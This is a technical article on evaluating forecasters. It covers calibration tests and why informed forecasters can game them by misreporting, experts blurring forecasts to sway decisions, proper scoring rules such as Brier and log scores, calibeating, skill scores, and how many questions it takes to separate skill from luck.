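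But many charlatans accept too. With these numbers, a charlatan declines only if she puts the chance of a wet month strictly between 45% and 55%. If she is confident of either outcome, rightly or wrongly, she expects to make money. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, because a charlatan may hold any belief that an expert may hold.

They also prove that if experts can't learn anything after signing, a contract acceptable to all of them is also acceptable to every charlatan. The buyer has to know roughly how much an expert can learn and at what cost, and the penalty has to be large enough to make learning worthwhile. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payoff, not about risk.

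### What a tournament or a review panel could use

In a tournament, several people already answer the same questions, so comparing their likelihoods takes almost no extra work. The organisers should compare forecasts made at the same time, because a later forecast can draw on more news. To test whether the leader knows anything, they can add their own baseline forecast and require her likelihood to be at least 20 times the baseline's. If the baseline's probabilities are right, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that ratio, however she forecasts and however often the organisers check. Forecaster A's lead of 3.5 over B would be well below that threshold.

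A review panel with only one expert to assess can do the same by writing down its own probabilities before it sees hers. This is a practical version of Stewart's test, and it has the same drawback. An expert who agrees with the panel will fail even if she is right, but the panel would have learned little from her forecasts anyway. If she says the subject is too uncertain to forecast yet, the panel can ask her to name a date by which she will make a sharp prediction, as Al-Najjar and colleagues propose.

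The other methods are harder to use. The whole-theory test needs to know what a forecaster would have predicted after events that never happened. A panel can get this from a computer model, but getting it from a person is impractical, and the test has no deadline in either case. The factoring test is useful only as a proof. A contract could work for a paid consultant who is willing to risk more than her fee, but a tournament that fined entrants $100 for a wrong answer would probably attract few people.

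## How an informed forecaster gains by misreporting to a calibration test

An informed forecaster can pass a calibration test by telling the truth. But she can often get a lower calibration error by misreporting, and if she has a stake in what people do with her forecasts, she can mislead them and still pass the test.

### Correcting bad luck with later forecasts

Suppose a forecaster forecasts 300 yes/no questions in order and learns each outcome before the next question. The first 100 are tosses of a fair coin, where heads counts as yes. The next 100 are certain to resolve no and the last 100 yes, and she knows all this. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* uses an example of this form, adapted from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024).

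If she tells the truth, she says 50%, then 0%, then 100%, a hundred times each. Suppose 56 of the 100 coin tosses land heads. Her last 200 forecasts are perfect, but the coin landed heads 6 percentage points more often than she forecast, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06 × 100/300 = 0.02, entirely because of luck.

She can remove this error by saying 50% on 12 of the questions that are certain to resolve no. She has then said 50% on 112 questions, 56 of which resolved yes, so her ECE is zero. If there had been 44 heads, she would have used 12 of the questions certain to resolve yes instead. She needs two extra forecasts of 50% for each head above or below 50, so she never needs more than 100.

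| Forecasts after 56 heads | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.02 | 0.083 |
| 50% on 12 of the certain noes as well | 0 | 0.093 |
| 50% on all 300 questions | 0.02 | 0.250 |

Each false 50% adds 0.25 to her total squared error, so all 12 raise her Brier score by 0.01. On average the number of heads differs from 50 by about four, so misreporting lowers her expected ECE from about 0.013 to zero and raises her expected Brier score by about 0.007. The ECE depends little on knowledge here, since someone who says 50% throughout (last row of the table) does as well on it as the truthful forecaster.

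In Haghtalab and colleagues' original version, the forecaster predicts a repeating sequence of a coin toss, a certain no and a certain yes. She says 50% on each toss, then says 50% again on the certain no if the toss landed heads, or on the certain yes if it landed tails. This keeps her calibrated throughout but doubles her Brier score.

She can also prepare for bad luck in advance. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, describe a case where only certain yeses follow the coin tosses, so she could not make up for too many heads. She says 62.5% on every toss, which is almost certainly too high, and keeps saying it on the certain yeses until the frequency of yeses is close to 62.5%. If 100 tosses give 56 heads, this takes 17 certain yeses, which bring the total to 73 out of 117, or 62.4%.

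An informed forecaster can gain by misreporting even when no outcome is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues considered independent questions whose true chances all stay away from 0% and 100%. After $T$ such questions, a truthful forecaster's total smooth calibration error, which pools nearby forecasts, is of order $\sqrt T$, while a forecaster who misreports can keep it below some power of $\log T$.

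This trick matters mainly when a small difference in calibration decides something, such as which of two good forecasters ranks first, because it can only remove sampling error, which is small in a long record with few distinct forecasts. The forecaster must also learn some answers while she still has questions left to forecast, and a tester may notice if she gives 50% on a question that everyone knew was settled. A forecaster judged by her Brier score has no reason to try the trick.

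### Pooling without feedback

A forecaster who learns no answers until the end can still improve her calibration score by giving the same forecast to questions with different chances. Suppose 100 questions have a true chance of 40% and another 100 have a true chance of 60%. If she reports these chances, her ECE averages about 0.039, because luck moves the observed frequency in each group away from her forecast. If she says 50% on all 200, deviations in one group can offset those in the other, and her ECE averages about 0.028. Her Brier score gets worse, from 0.24 to 0.25.

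Hartline and colleagues proved that an informed forecaster can gain by misreporting on every calibration measure known before theirs. If she replaces each forecast with the average of all her forecasts, her error never rises, whatever the outcomes. This is a more serious problem than misreporting to correct for bad luck, because she doesn't need to see any outcomes and the gain can be large, especially compared with truthful forecasts that never repeat a number.

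### Three requirements for a calibration measure

The papers on this problem look for a measure with three properties:

- It is truthful if an informed forecaster can never lower her expected error by reporting something other than the true probabilities.
- It is complete if the expected error of calibrated forecasts shrinks to zero as the record grows.
- It is sound if the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts does not shrink to zero.

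Any two of truthfulness, completeness and soundness are easy to achieve. A measure that gives everyone zero is truthful and complete but not sound. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, since a truthful forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 however many tosses she forecasts. The ECE is sound, and it is complete if forecasters use a limited set of probabilities, but it isn't truthful.

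Haghtalab and colleagues were the first to study truthfulness systematically. In 2024 they found a measure that is complete, sound and approximately truthful. The tester tosses a coin for each question to decide whether it counts, then computes the smooth calibration error on the questions that do. The score is the average of this error over all possible selections.

In the 300-question example, the forecaster who says 50% on some of the certain questions balances her full record exactly, but a random half of it usually won't balance. Her average error on this measure is about 0.0069, roughly a quarter less than the truthful forecaster's 0.0094. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that a truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable expected error. However, their measure doesn't prevent a forecaster who knows nothing from keeping her total error to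 order $\sqrt T$ on every sequence of outcomes.

### When people act on the forecasts

Qiao and Zhao call a measure decision-theoretic if a low error guarantees low regret for anyone who takes the forecasts at face value. Regret is how much better that person would have done by acting on one fixed probability throughout. Qiao and Zhao proved in 2025 that no measure for sequential forecasts can be decision-theoretic, complete and even roughly truthful at the same time.

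Their proof uses a sequence of questions whose true chances are all very close to 50%. Suppose they lie between 49% and 51%, and the first is 50%. After a yes, all later chances are higher than the current one, and after a no, they are all lower. Each new chance is halfway between the remaining limits. If the answers are yes, no, no, yes, the chances are 50%, 50.5%, 50.25% and 50.125%.

Someone who bets on yes when the forecast is above 50.2% and on no when it is below loses all four bets if the forecaster tells the truth. Some threshold separates the forecasts this way however long the sequence is, so a decision-theoretic measure has to give the truthful forecaster a large error. A forecaster who says 50% every time is almost calibrated, so a complete measure has to give her a small error. Under a measure that is both decision-theoretic and complete, the forecaster therefore gets a smaller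 error by rounding her forecasts to 50% than by telling the truth.

Real chances rarely depend so precisely on earlier answers. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects each true chance. Their measure, the subsampled step calibration error, is based on the gap between the total of all forecasts at or below a threshold and the number of those events that happened. It uses the threshold with the largest gap and, like Haghtalab and colleagues' measure, averages over random selections of questions. With the noise, a forecaster who reports the true chances has an expected error within a modest factor of the lowest possible.

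Even with noise, an informed forecaster can gain by misreporting under an older decision-theoretic measure, the U-calibration error, which is the largest regret that any user could have. Suppose half of 200 questions have a true chance of 20% and half have a true chance of 80%. A forecaster who reports these chances usually has some error because of luck. If she reports 40% and 60% instead, her error is zero unless more than 40 of the 100 unlikely events happen, fewer than 60 of the 100 likely ones happen, or the total number of events is below 80 or above 120. The chance of any of these is about 0.03%.

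Her exaggerated caution can still hurt users. A builder who covers his concrete whenever the chance of rain is above 30% would now also cover it on days when the chance is 20%. U-calibration measures his regret only against acting on a single fixed probability. He would also have covered the concrete every day if he had acted on the base rate of 50%, so he has no regret.

### A truthful measure for batches

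A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if all the forecasts are due before any answer arrives and the outcomes are independent. Hartline and colleagues found the first such measure that is also complete and sound, the averaged two-bin calibration error. For each number $q$ between 0 and 1, the tester splits the questions into those with forecasts below $q$ and the rest. In each bin he adds up forecast minus outcome and squares the total. He then adds the two squares, divides by $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of questions, and averages the result over all values of $q$.

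To see why lying doesn't help, let $p_t$ be the true chance on question $t$, $c_t$ the forecast and $a_t$ the outcome. For any bin $S$,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t\in S}(c_t-a_t)\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_{t\in S}(c_t-p_t)\Big)^2+\sum_{t\in S}p_t(1-p_t).$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero if she tells the truth. The second is the variance due to luck. Variances of independent outcomes add up, so its total over both bins is the same however her forecasts divide the questions. She therefore can't reduce her expected error by lying. The usual binned squared error divides by the size of each bin, which is why pooling lowers it.

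For the 40% and 60% questions, truthful forecasts and a constant 50% forecast have the same expected error, 0.0012, so pooling no longer helps. If the questions are a random sample, so that the mix of true chances varies, truthful forecasts are strictly better.

The measure would suit a tournament in which everyone submits before the first question resolves, or an evaluation of a statistical model on a fixed set of independent cases. It fails when the forecaster gets feedback. In the 300-question example with 56 heads, the truthful forecaster's error is $6^2/300^2=0.0004$, while the forecaster who also says 50% on 12 questions she knows will resolve no again gets zero. Her choice of bins depends on the outcomes, which violates an assumption of the proof.

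### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proved in 2026 that no measure for forecasts made with feedback can be exactly truthful, complete and sound. Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved closely related results the same year.

An informed forecaster can improve her apparent calibration by misreporting after a very unlikely run of outcomes. Suppose there are 50 tosses of a fair coin, followed by 50 questions that are certain to resolve yes. Once in about $10^{15}$ attempts, all 50 tosses resolve no. A truthful forecaster will then have said 50% on 50 questions that all resolved no and 100% on 50 that all resolved yes, so her record looks badly miscalibrated. If she instead keeps saying 50% on the last 50 questions, she will have said 50% on 100 questions, half of which resolved yes, and her record looks perfectly calibrated.

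Suppose the order of the questions doesn't affect the error. With enough questions, a complete and sound measure has to give the second record a lower error than the first. The forecaster can therefore say 50% throughout if this case happens and tell the truth otherwise. Her expected error is then slightly lower than if she always told the truth.

The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order. It compares two kinds of record in which a fair coin decides every answer. In the calibrated kind, every forecast is 50%, and in the miscalibrated kind, the forecast is 50% when the answer is no and 100% when it is yes. With enough questions, the second kind must have a higher expected error. The proof then turns the first kind into the second one question at a time. At least one of these changes must raise the expected error, and each change only moves the forecast on a yes from 50%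 to 100%. So there is some history after which a forecaster facing a certain yes does better by saying 50%.

She gains only if that history occurs, and its probability can shrink exponentially with the number of questions, $T$. The proof shows that she gains at least $2^{2-T}/T$ times the difference between the two kinds of record. For 100 questions, this minimum is about $3\times10^{-32}$ of the difference, which is too small to be worth pursuing.

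The same paper shows that the gain can be about this size. Its measure subtracts an allowance for luck from the smooth calibration error and counts any negative result as zero. In the 300-question example, an allowance of 0.05 gives the truthful forecaster an error of exactly zero unless the number of heads differs from 50 by more than 15. A difference that large occurs about 0.2% of the time, so the most she could gain on average by misreporting falls from about 0.013 to about 0.00001. However, the measure also ignores real miscalibration smaller than the allowance. The paper lets the allowance shrink as the record grows, but slowly enough that the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially.

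Approximate truthfulness is therefore good enough in practice, but requiring exact truthfulness limits what a measure can detect. If the chance of rain is 75% every day, an exactly truthful measure can give someone who always says 50% at most three times the expected error of someone who always says 75%. So if the truthful forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero, the other forecaster's must shrink to zero too.

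### An expert who wants to influence a decision

The expert in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* cares about what the user does, whereas the forecaster discussed so far has only wanted a low error. The user follows the expert's forecasts as long as she passes a calibration test, and ignores them when she fails. Failing hurts her enough that she doesn't want to do it often.

Suppose each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and in the long run she says each half the time. She could instead say 60% on two-thirds of the days after a wet day and one-third of the days after a dry one, and 40% on the rest. It will rain on 60% of the days when she says 60%, because $\tfrac23\times80\%+\tfrac13\times20\%=60\%$, and on 40% of the days when she says 40%, so she is still perfectly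 calibrated. But if she says 100% and 0%, she fails, because no group of days she can pick in advance has a long-run rain frequency above 80% or below 20%.

In general, she can take days with different true chances, mix them in any proportions, and give them all a forecast equal to their average true chance. The resulting distribution of forecasts is a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful one, which means it has the same average but is less spread out. The paper proves that, if the process has stable long-run frequencies, these are exactly the distributions that can pass a calibration test in the long run.

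This leaves an expert room to mislead. Suppose covering the concrete now costs the builder $600 and rain on uncovered concrete still costs him $1,000, so he covers it if the chance of rain is at least 60%. The expert earns a commission on every cover. If she is truthful, he buys covers on half the days. She can sell more by reporting 60% on all the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and reporting 20% on the rest.

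| The expert's forecasts | Days with a cover | Builder's average cost per day | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | 50% | $400 | 0.16 |
| Blurred: 60% or 20% | 75% | $500 | 0.22 |
| Always 50% | 0% | $500 | 0.25 |

It rains on 60% of the days when she says 60% and on 20% of the other days, so she passes the calibration test. She sells 50% more covers, and the builder does no better than if he had known only the base rate. He can't tell this from his own results either. On the 60% days, covering and not covering cost him the same on average, so he has no reason to regret following her advice.

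The expert needs to know the weather to blur her forecasts this way, because she has to choose which days to mix. An uninformed expert could also stay calibrated by learning the base rate and forecasting 50% every day, but she would sell no covers.

The forecaster will sometimes want to blur her forecasts only a little. The paper gives the example of a financial platform whose truthful forecasts would be 5% and 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, while precise ones improve its reputation. For some weights on these two aims, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best are 15% and 85%.

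An expert's conflict of interest is a bigger practical problem than the small gains from correcting bad luck, because a longer record doesn't reduce it. It can arise wherever a forecaster profits from the user's decision, for example when a financial analyst earns commission on the assets she recommends. Blurring her forecasts worsens the weather forecaster's Brier score, but a builder who has seen only the blurred forecasts can't tell whether she is hiding something or the weather is hard to predict. An honest rival with the same knowledge would expose her quickly, because after 30 days the rival's forecasts would typically have given the weather over that period about 50 times the probability that hers did.

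The builder might instead treat her percentages as labels and learn from experience what to do after each one. This can leave him worse off. In another of the paper's examples, the expert uses two labels honestly for the first half of the record and then swaps their meanings. The user has learned the old meanings and keeps acting on them for some time, so the expert's average payoff is 2.55, compared with the 2 she could get under a calibration test. It is still not known which tests would make honesty the best policy for such an expert.

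## What a good proper score shows

The forecasters who misreported to improve their calibration, or to sell more concrete covers, all made their Brier scores worse. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the forecaster reports her real probability. But a forecaster can also get a good Brier score by answering easy questions or using other people's forecasts.

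### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose the true chance of rain is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$. Her squared error is $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p-2pq+q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if $q=p$. If the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The algebra is the same if $p$ is only what she believes, so she always expects her best score from reporting her belief.

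Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the score is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for falsely saying 100%. Forecasters would therefore do best by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". John McCarthy first stated the general condition for a proper score clearly in 1956.

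The other common proper score is the logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The expected score again splits into two parts:

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)=H(p)+\Big[p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big],$$

where $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the event is. The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) points out, it is never negative and is zero only for an honest report, so this score is proper too. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Al-Najjar and Weinstein use to compare experts.

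Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 10% and half have 50%. Ann says 2% on the 10% questions and gives the true chance on the rest. Beth says 40% on the 50% questions and gives the true chance on the rest. On the questions each gets wrong, the error adds 0.0064 to Ann's expected Brier score and 0.01 to Beth's, but it adds 0.084 to Ann's expected logarithmic score and 0.020 to Beth's. Ann therefore does better on the Brier score and Beth on the logarithmic one, and asking more questions won't change that. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the tester has to choose a score to suit the use of the forecasts. The choice matters most for very rare events. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

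Propriety means only that a scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain and truthfully says 50% has responded to that incentive as well as an honest expert.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Only the term $(q-p)^2$ in the expected Brier score depends on the forecaster. The term $p(1-p)$ measures the difficulty of the question. It is 0.25 for a fair coin flip, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and about 0.02 for one with a 98% chance.

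Suppose a tester passes anyone with a Brier score of 0.20 or less. A perfectly informed forecaster predicting fair coin flips scores 0.25 and fails. On questions with a true chance of 2%, an uninformed forecaster who says 40% every time has an expected score of 0.0196 + 0.1444, or 0.164, and passes.

No strategy, even a randomised one, gives an ignorant forecaster a good chance of passing this test on every possible sequence of outcomes. If fair coins decide the outcomes, any forecaster has at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of averaging 0.20 or less over 100 questions, so for each strategy there is at least one sequence on which it almost certainly fails. The manipulation theorems don't apply, because they assume that the test rarely fails an informed forecaster. This test always fails a forecaster who knows the coins are fair, since she says 50% each time and scores 0.25. If the pass mark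 were raised to 0.25, she would pass, but so would anyone who says 50% to every question.

Question difficulty can affect scores far more than differences between forecasters do. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analysed the Brier scores of seven AI models on a shared set of questions. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in individual scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. The second figure is uncertain because there were only seven models, and the paper doesn't present it as a general law. Part of the 85.2% is also luck, since a surprising outcome worsens the score of every model that considered it unlikely. Still, the figures show that one can learn little by comparing the scores of two models that answered different questions.

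A proper score gives forecasters a reason to be honest on the questions they answer, but no reason to answer hard ones, so those who choose their own questions can improve their average by skipping the hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows when a forecaster who wants a low average should decline to answer. If her average so far is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, she should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the chance exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% would raise her average whatever happened, because it would miss by more than 0.4.

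### Calibeating

Foster and Hart nevertheless argue that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration, because a forecaster who knows nothing can eliminate the calibration part of the score by hedging, but not the refinement part.

A corrector can adjust an expert's rain forecasts while keeping the way she sorts days into groups. Whenever she says 70%, the corrector announces how often it rained on the earlier days when she said 70%. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because in the long run the corrector's Brier score beats hers by at least her calibration score.

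In one example, an expert's 70% forecasts come true only 40% of the time. Her average squared error on those days is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. Replacing each 70% with 40% would have reduced it to 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 gap between her forecast and the actual frequency.

The corrector has to estimate the 40% from the record. A slightly better version of the rule adds one imaginary day, counted as half rainy, which also provides a forecast for the first day. The table applies this version to ten days on which the expert said 70% and it rained on four.

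| Day | Corrected forecast | Weather | Expert's squared error | Corrector's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | dry | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | wet | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 50% | dry | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 38% | dry | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 30% | wet | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 42% | dry | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 36% | wet | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 44% | dry | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 39% | dry | 0.49 | 0.15 |
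| 10 | 35% | wet | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The corrector is already ahead after ten days, though still well short of the 0.24 that hindsight would give. To see why the remaining gap closes, take the simpler rule without the imaginary day. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the outcomes on the days with the same forecast, and $\bar a_i$ the average of the first $i$ of them. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(a_i-\bar a_{i-1})^2 .$$

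The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the final frequency from the start. The right side is the sum of the corrector's squared errors, each reduced by a fraction $1/i$. No squared error exceeds 1, so the corrector's total exceeds the hindsight total by at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which is no more than $\ln n+1$. This bound holds even if the frequency of rain drifts or an opponent picks the weather.

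The imaginary day cuts the bound to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If the expert uses only the eleven forecasts 0%, 10%, ..., 100%, the corrector's Brier score exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most 0.04 after 500 days and 0.005 after 5,000. Foster and Hart prove that no method can guarantee a gap that shrinks at a faster rate. Chen, Huang and colleagues show in *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) that the idea also works for other proper scores. They group the days by the expert's forecast and run a separate copy of a standard learning method on each group. Each copy does nearly as well as the best constant forecast for its group.

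The corrector uses the number 70 only as a label. The expert could announce "a red day" instead, as long as she repeats her labels. If she never repeats one, the corrector has no earlier days with the same label to consult. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) notes that calibeating is then impossible.

The corrected forecasts may also be miscalibrated, and a third person could then calibeat the corrector. Hu and colleagues give a randomised method that prevents this. It needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$ forecasts to keep the calibration error below $\varepsilon$ and the Brier score within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert's refinement score, while earlier methods needed $1/\varepsilon^4$. For an error of ten percentage points, that is about 1,000 forecasts instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

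A person who knows nothing about the weather can get a better Brier score than an expert by correcting the expert's labels, if those labels are bad enough. All the knowledge about the weather in the corrected forecasts still comes from the expert.

### Weighting other forecasters

Someone who can see several forecasters' forecasts before giving her own can do nearly as well as the best of them, even without knowing beforehand who that will be. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) gives the best possible method. She starts by giving each forecaster equal weight. After each question, she multiplies each forecaster's weight by $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between that forecaster's forecast and the outcome. Her own forecast is close to the weighted average of theirs.

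For example, if Carla and Dora have equal weights and forecast 80% and 40%, the method gives 58.5%. If the event happens, Carla's share of the weight rises from 50% to 65%. Once Carla's total squared error is 1 lower than Dora's, she has about seven times Dora's weight.

The method chooses its forecast so that, whatever happens, the total weight falls at least as fast as a single weight would if it were multiplied each time by $e^{-2d^2}$ for the copyist's own error $d$. If $L$ is her total squared error at the end, the total weight is then at most $e^{-2L}$. The best of the $N$ forecasters, with total squared error $L^*$, has a weight of $e^{-2L^*}/N$, which can't be more than the total. Therefore

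$$\frac{e^{-2L^*}}{N}\le e^{-2L},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L\le L^*+\frac{\ln N}{2}.$$

With ten forecasters, the copyist's total is at most 1.15 above the best forecaster's, however many questions there are. Over 500 questions, that is about 0.002 per question. In the made-up year, the forecaster who sorted the days well beat the base rate by 0.077, so a copyist who could see her forecasts would look almost as skilled as she did.

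Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on 6,473 English football matches, using odds from eight bookmakers, and on 10,087 tennis matches, using odds from four. In both cases the method's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker, although some of the other bookmakers did poorly.

A copyist can even score better than every forecaster she copies. In Chen and colleagues' method, she first calibeats each forecaster separately and then combines the corrected forecasts using weights. In the long run, her Brier score is at least as good as the best forecaster's refinement score, so she beats all the forecasters if they are all miscalibrated.

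To use these methods, a forecaster has to see the other forecasts in time and learn the outcomes as she goes. Without the outcomes she can still take a plain average, whose squared error is never higher than the average of the individual squared errors. Tournament organisers can hide entries until the deadline, but not market prices or published forecasts. To find out whether she has knowledge of her own, they should compare her score with that of a weighted combination of the forecasts she could have seen.

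### Skill scores

Comparing a score with a baseline removes some of the effect of difficulty. A perfect Brier score is zero, so the general skill score formula becomes

$$\text{Brier skill score}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}} .$$

If a share $\pi$ of the events happen, someone who always forecasts $\pi$ gets a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which this baseline is 0.16 and a model improves on it by 0.06, for a skill score of 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%. For the logarithmic score, the baseline is the entropy $H(\pi)$.

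What a positive skill score implies depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What a forecaster needs to beat it |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | A rough idea of how often such events happen |
| The base rate for all questions | Knowledge of which kinds of event are more common |
| A separate base rate for each kind of question | The ability to tell likelier cases from less likely ones of the same kind |
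| Other people's forecasts, made at the same time | Information or judgement that those forecasts don't already contain |

The forecaster who covered two towns beat the second of these baselines but not the third. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show how large the difference can be by imagining two islands with different climates and otherwise unpredictable weather. If the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, a forecaster who repeats these two numbers has a skill score of about 0.47 against the pooled base rate of 50%, and zero against each island's own rate. As the climates differ more, everyone's score against the pooled rate approaches 1, and the gap between good and mediocre forecasters shrinks.

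Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores altogether because they measure progress towards a perfect score that usually nobody could reach. Suppose the true chance is 70% on half the questions and 30% on the rest. A forecaster who knows these chances gets an average Brier score of 0.21, against a baseline of 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Her skill score is only 0.16, although nobody could expect to do better.

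Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft gives the example of two equally good systems that forecast a quantity such as temperature, and whose errors follow the same bell curve. The expected skill score of one against the other should be zero, but over $N$ forecasts it is $-2/(N-2)$, or −0.25 for ten forecasts. He prefers the plain difference between the two systems' scores, which does not have this bias.

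### Adjusting for difficulty

Score differences are also the usual way to compare forecasters who answer different questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the crowd's Brier score from each forecaster's, taking the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people as the crowd's forecast. Suppose Eva scores 0.22 on hard questions where the crowd scores 0.24, and Fay scores 0.06 on easy ones where the crowd scores 0.05. Fay's raw score is much better, but Eva beat the crowd by 0.02 and Fay was 0.01 worse than it.

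*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation of the scores on it. This puts all questions on one scale, but if organisers reward the result, the score is no longer proper. Suppose half the forecasters in a large field say 85% and the other half say 95%. Their Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the division gives an error nine times as much weight when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 90% would then do best to report about 99%. Subtracting the average doesn't cause this problem by itself, as long as her own forecast doesn't affect that average.

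Subtracting an average can also be unfair when the people who answer a question are unusually good. If only specialists attempt a question about monetary policy, the average score on it will be low, and a specialist who answers as well as the others will look mediocre. Evaluators can avoid this by estimating the difficulty $\gamma_i$ of each question and the ability of each forecaster together, from all the scores at once. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjusted score as

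$$\text{adjusted score}_i=\text{Brier score}_i-\gamma_i+\bar\gamma ,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is a reference value for average difficulty, and ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses a version of it. The estimates need some overlap between forecasters. If the specialists answer only monetary questions and nobody else does, the data can't show whether their low scores come from easy questions or from skill.

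## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Adjusting for difficulty makes two forecasters' scores comparable, but the difference between them can still be due to luck. Suppose every question has a true chance of 50%. Gail knows this and always says 50%, while Helen says 40% or 60% at random. Gail's squared error is always 0.25. Helen's is 0.16 when she leans the right way and 0.36 when she doesn't, so she averages 0.26. Gail's average is better by 0.01, but on any one question the difference is either 0.11 in her favour or 0.09 in Helen's. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.10, ten times its average.

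Averaging over $n$ questions shrinks that standard deviation to $0.10/\sqrt n$. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting Gail's advantage (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two are equally good. The expected difference then has to be 2.8 times its standard deviation, 1.96 times to reach significance and another 0.84 to get there 80% of the time. This gives

$$n=\left(2.8\times\frac{0.10}{0.01}\right)^2=784 .$$

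*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses the same pair of forecasters and gives a slightly lower standard deviation, 0.098, which would mean about 750 questions are needed. Either number is more than most human forecasters will ever answer. The Good Judgment Project resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far off the weaker forecaster is. If Helen's forecasts are all a distance $d$ from 50%, Gail's average advantage is $d^2$ and its standard deviation is $d$, so the tester needs $7.84/d^2$ questions. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

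| Helen's error on each question | Gail's average advantage | Questions for 80% power | Chance that Helen wins over 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 31% |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 | 16% |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 | 2% |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 87 | 0.1% |

The numbers are similar when the true chances vary. In 1,000 simulated contests, the true chances were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster reported them exactly, and the others added random noise to the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Noise of 0.5 moves a forecast by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions scored with the logarithmic score, the perfect forecaster lost to the one with noise of 1 about 8% of the time, and to the one with noise of 0.5 about 24% of the time. Even over 100 questions with a fairly large difference in skill, fewer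 than half of the comparisons were statistically significant.

If a tester knows that one of two forecasters is perfect and the other has noise of 0.5, then at these rates a win on a 50-question test multiplies the odds that the winner is the perfect one by 76/24, or about three.

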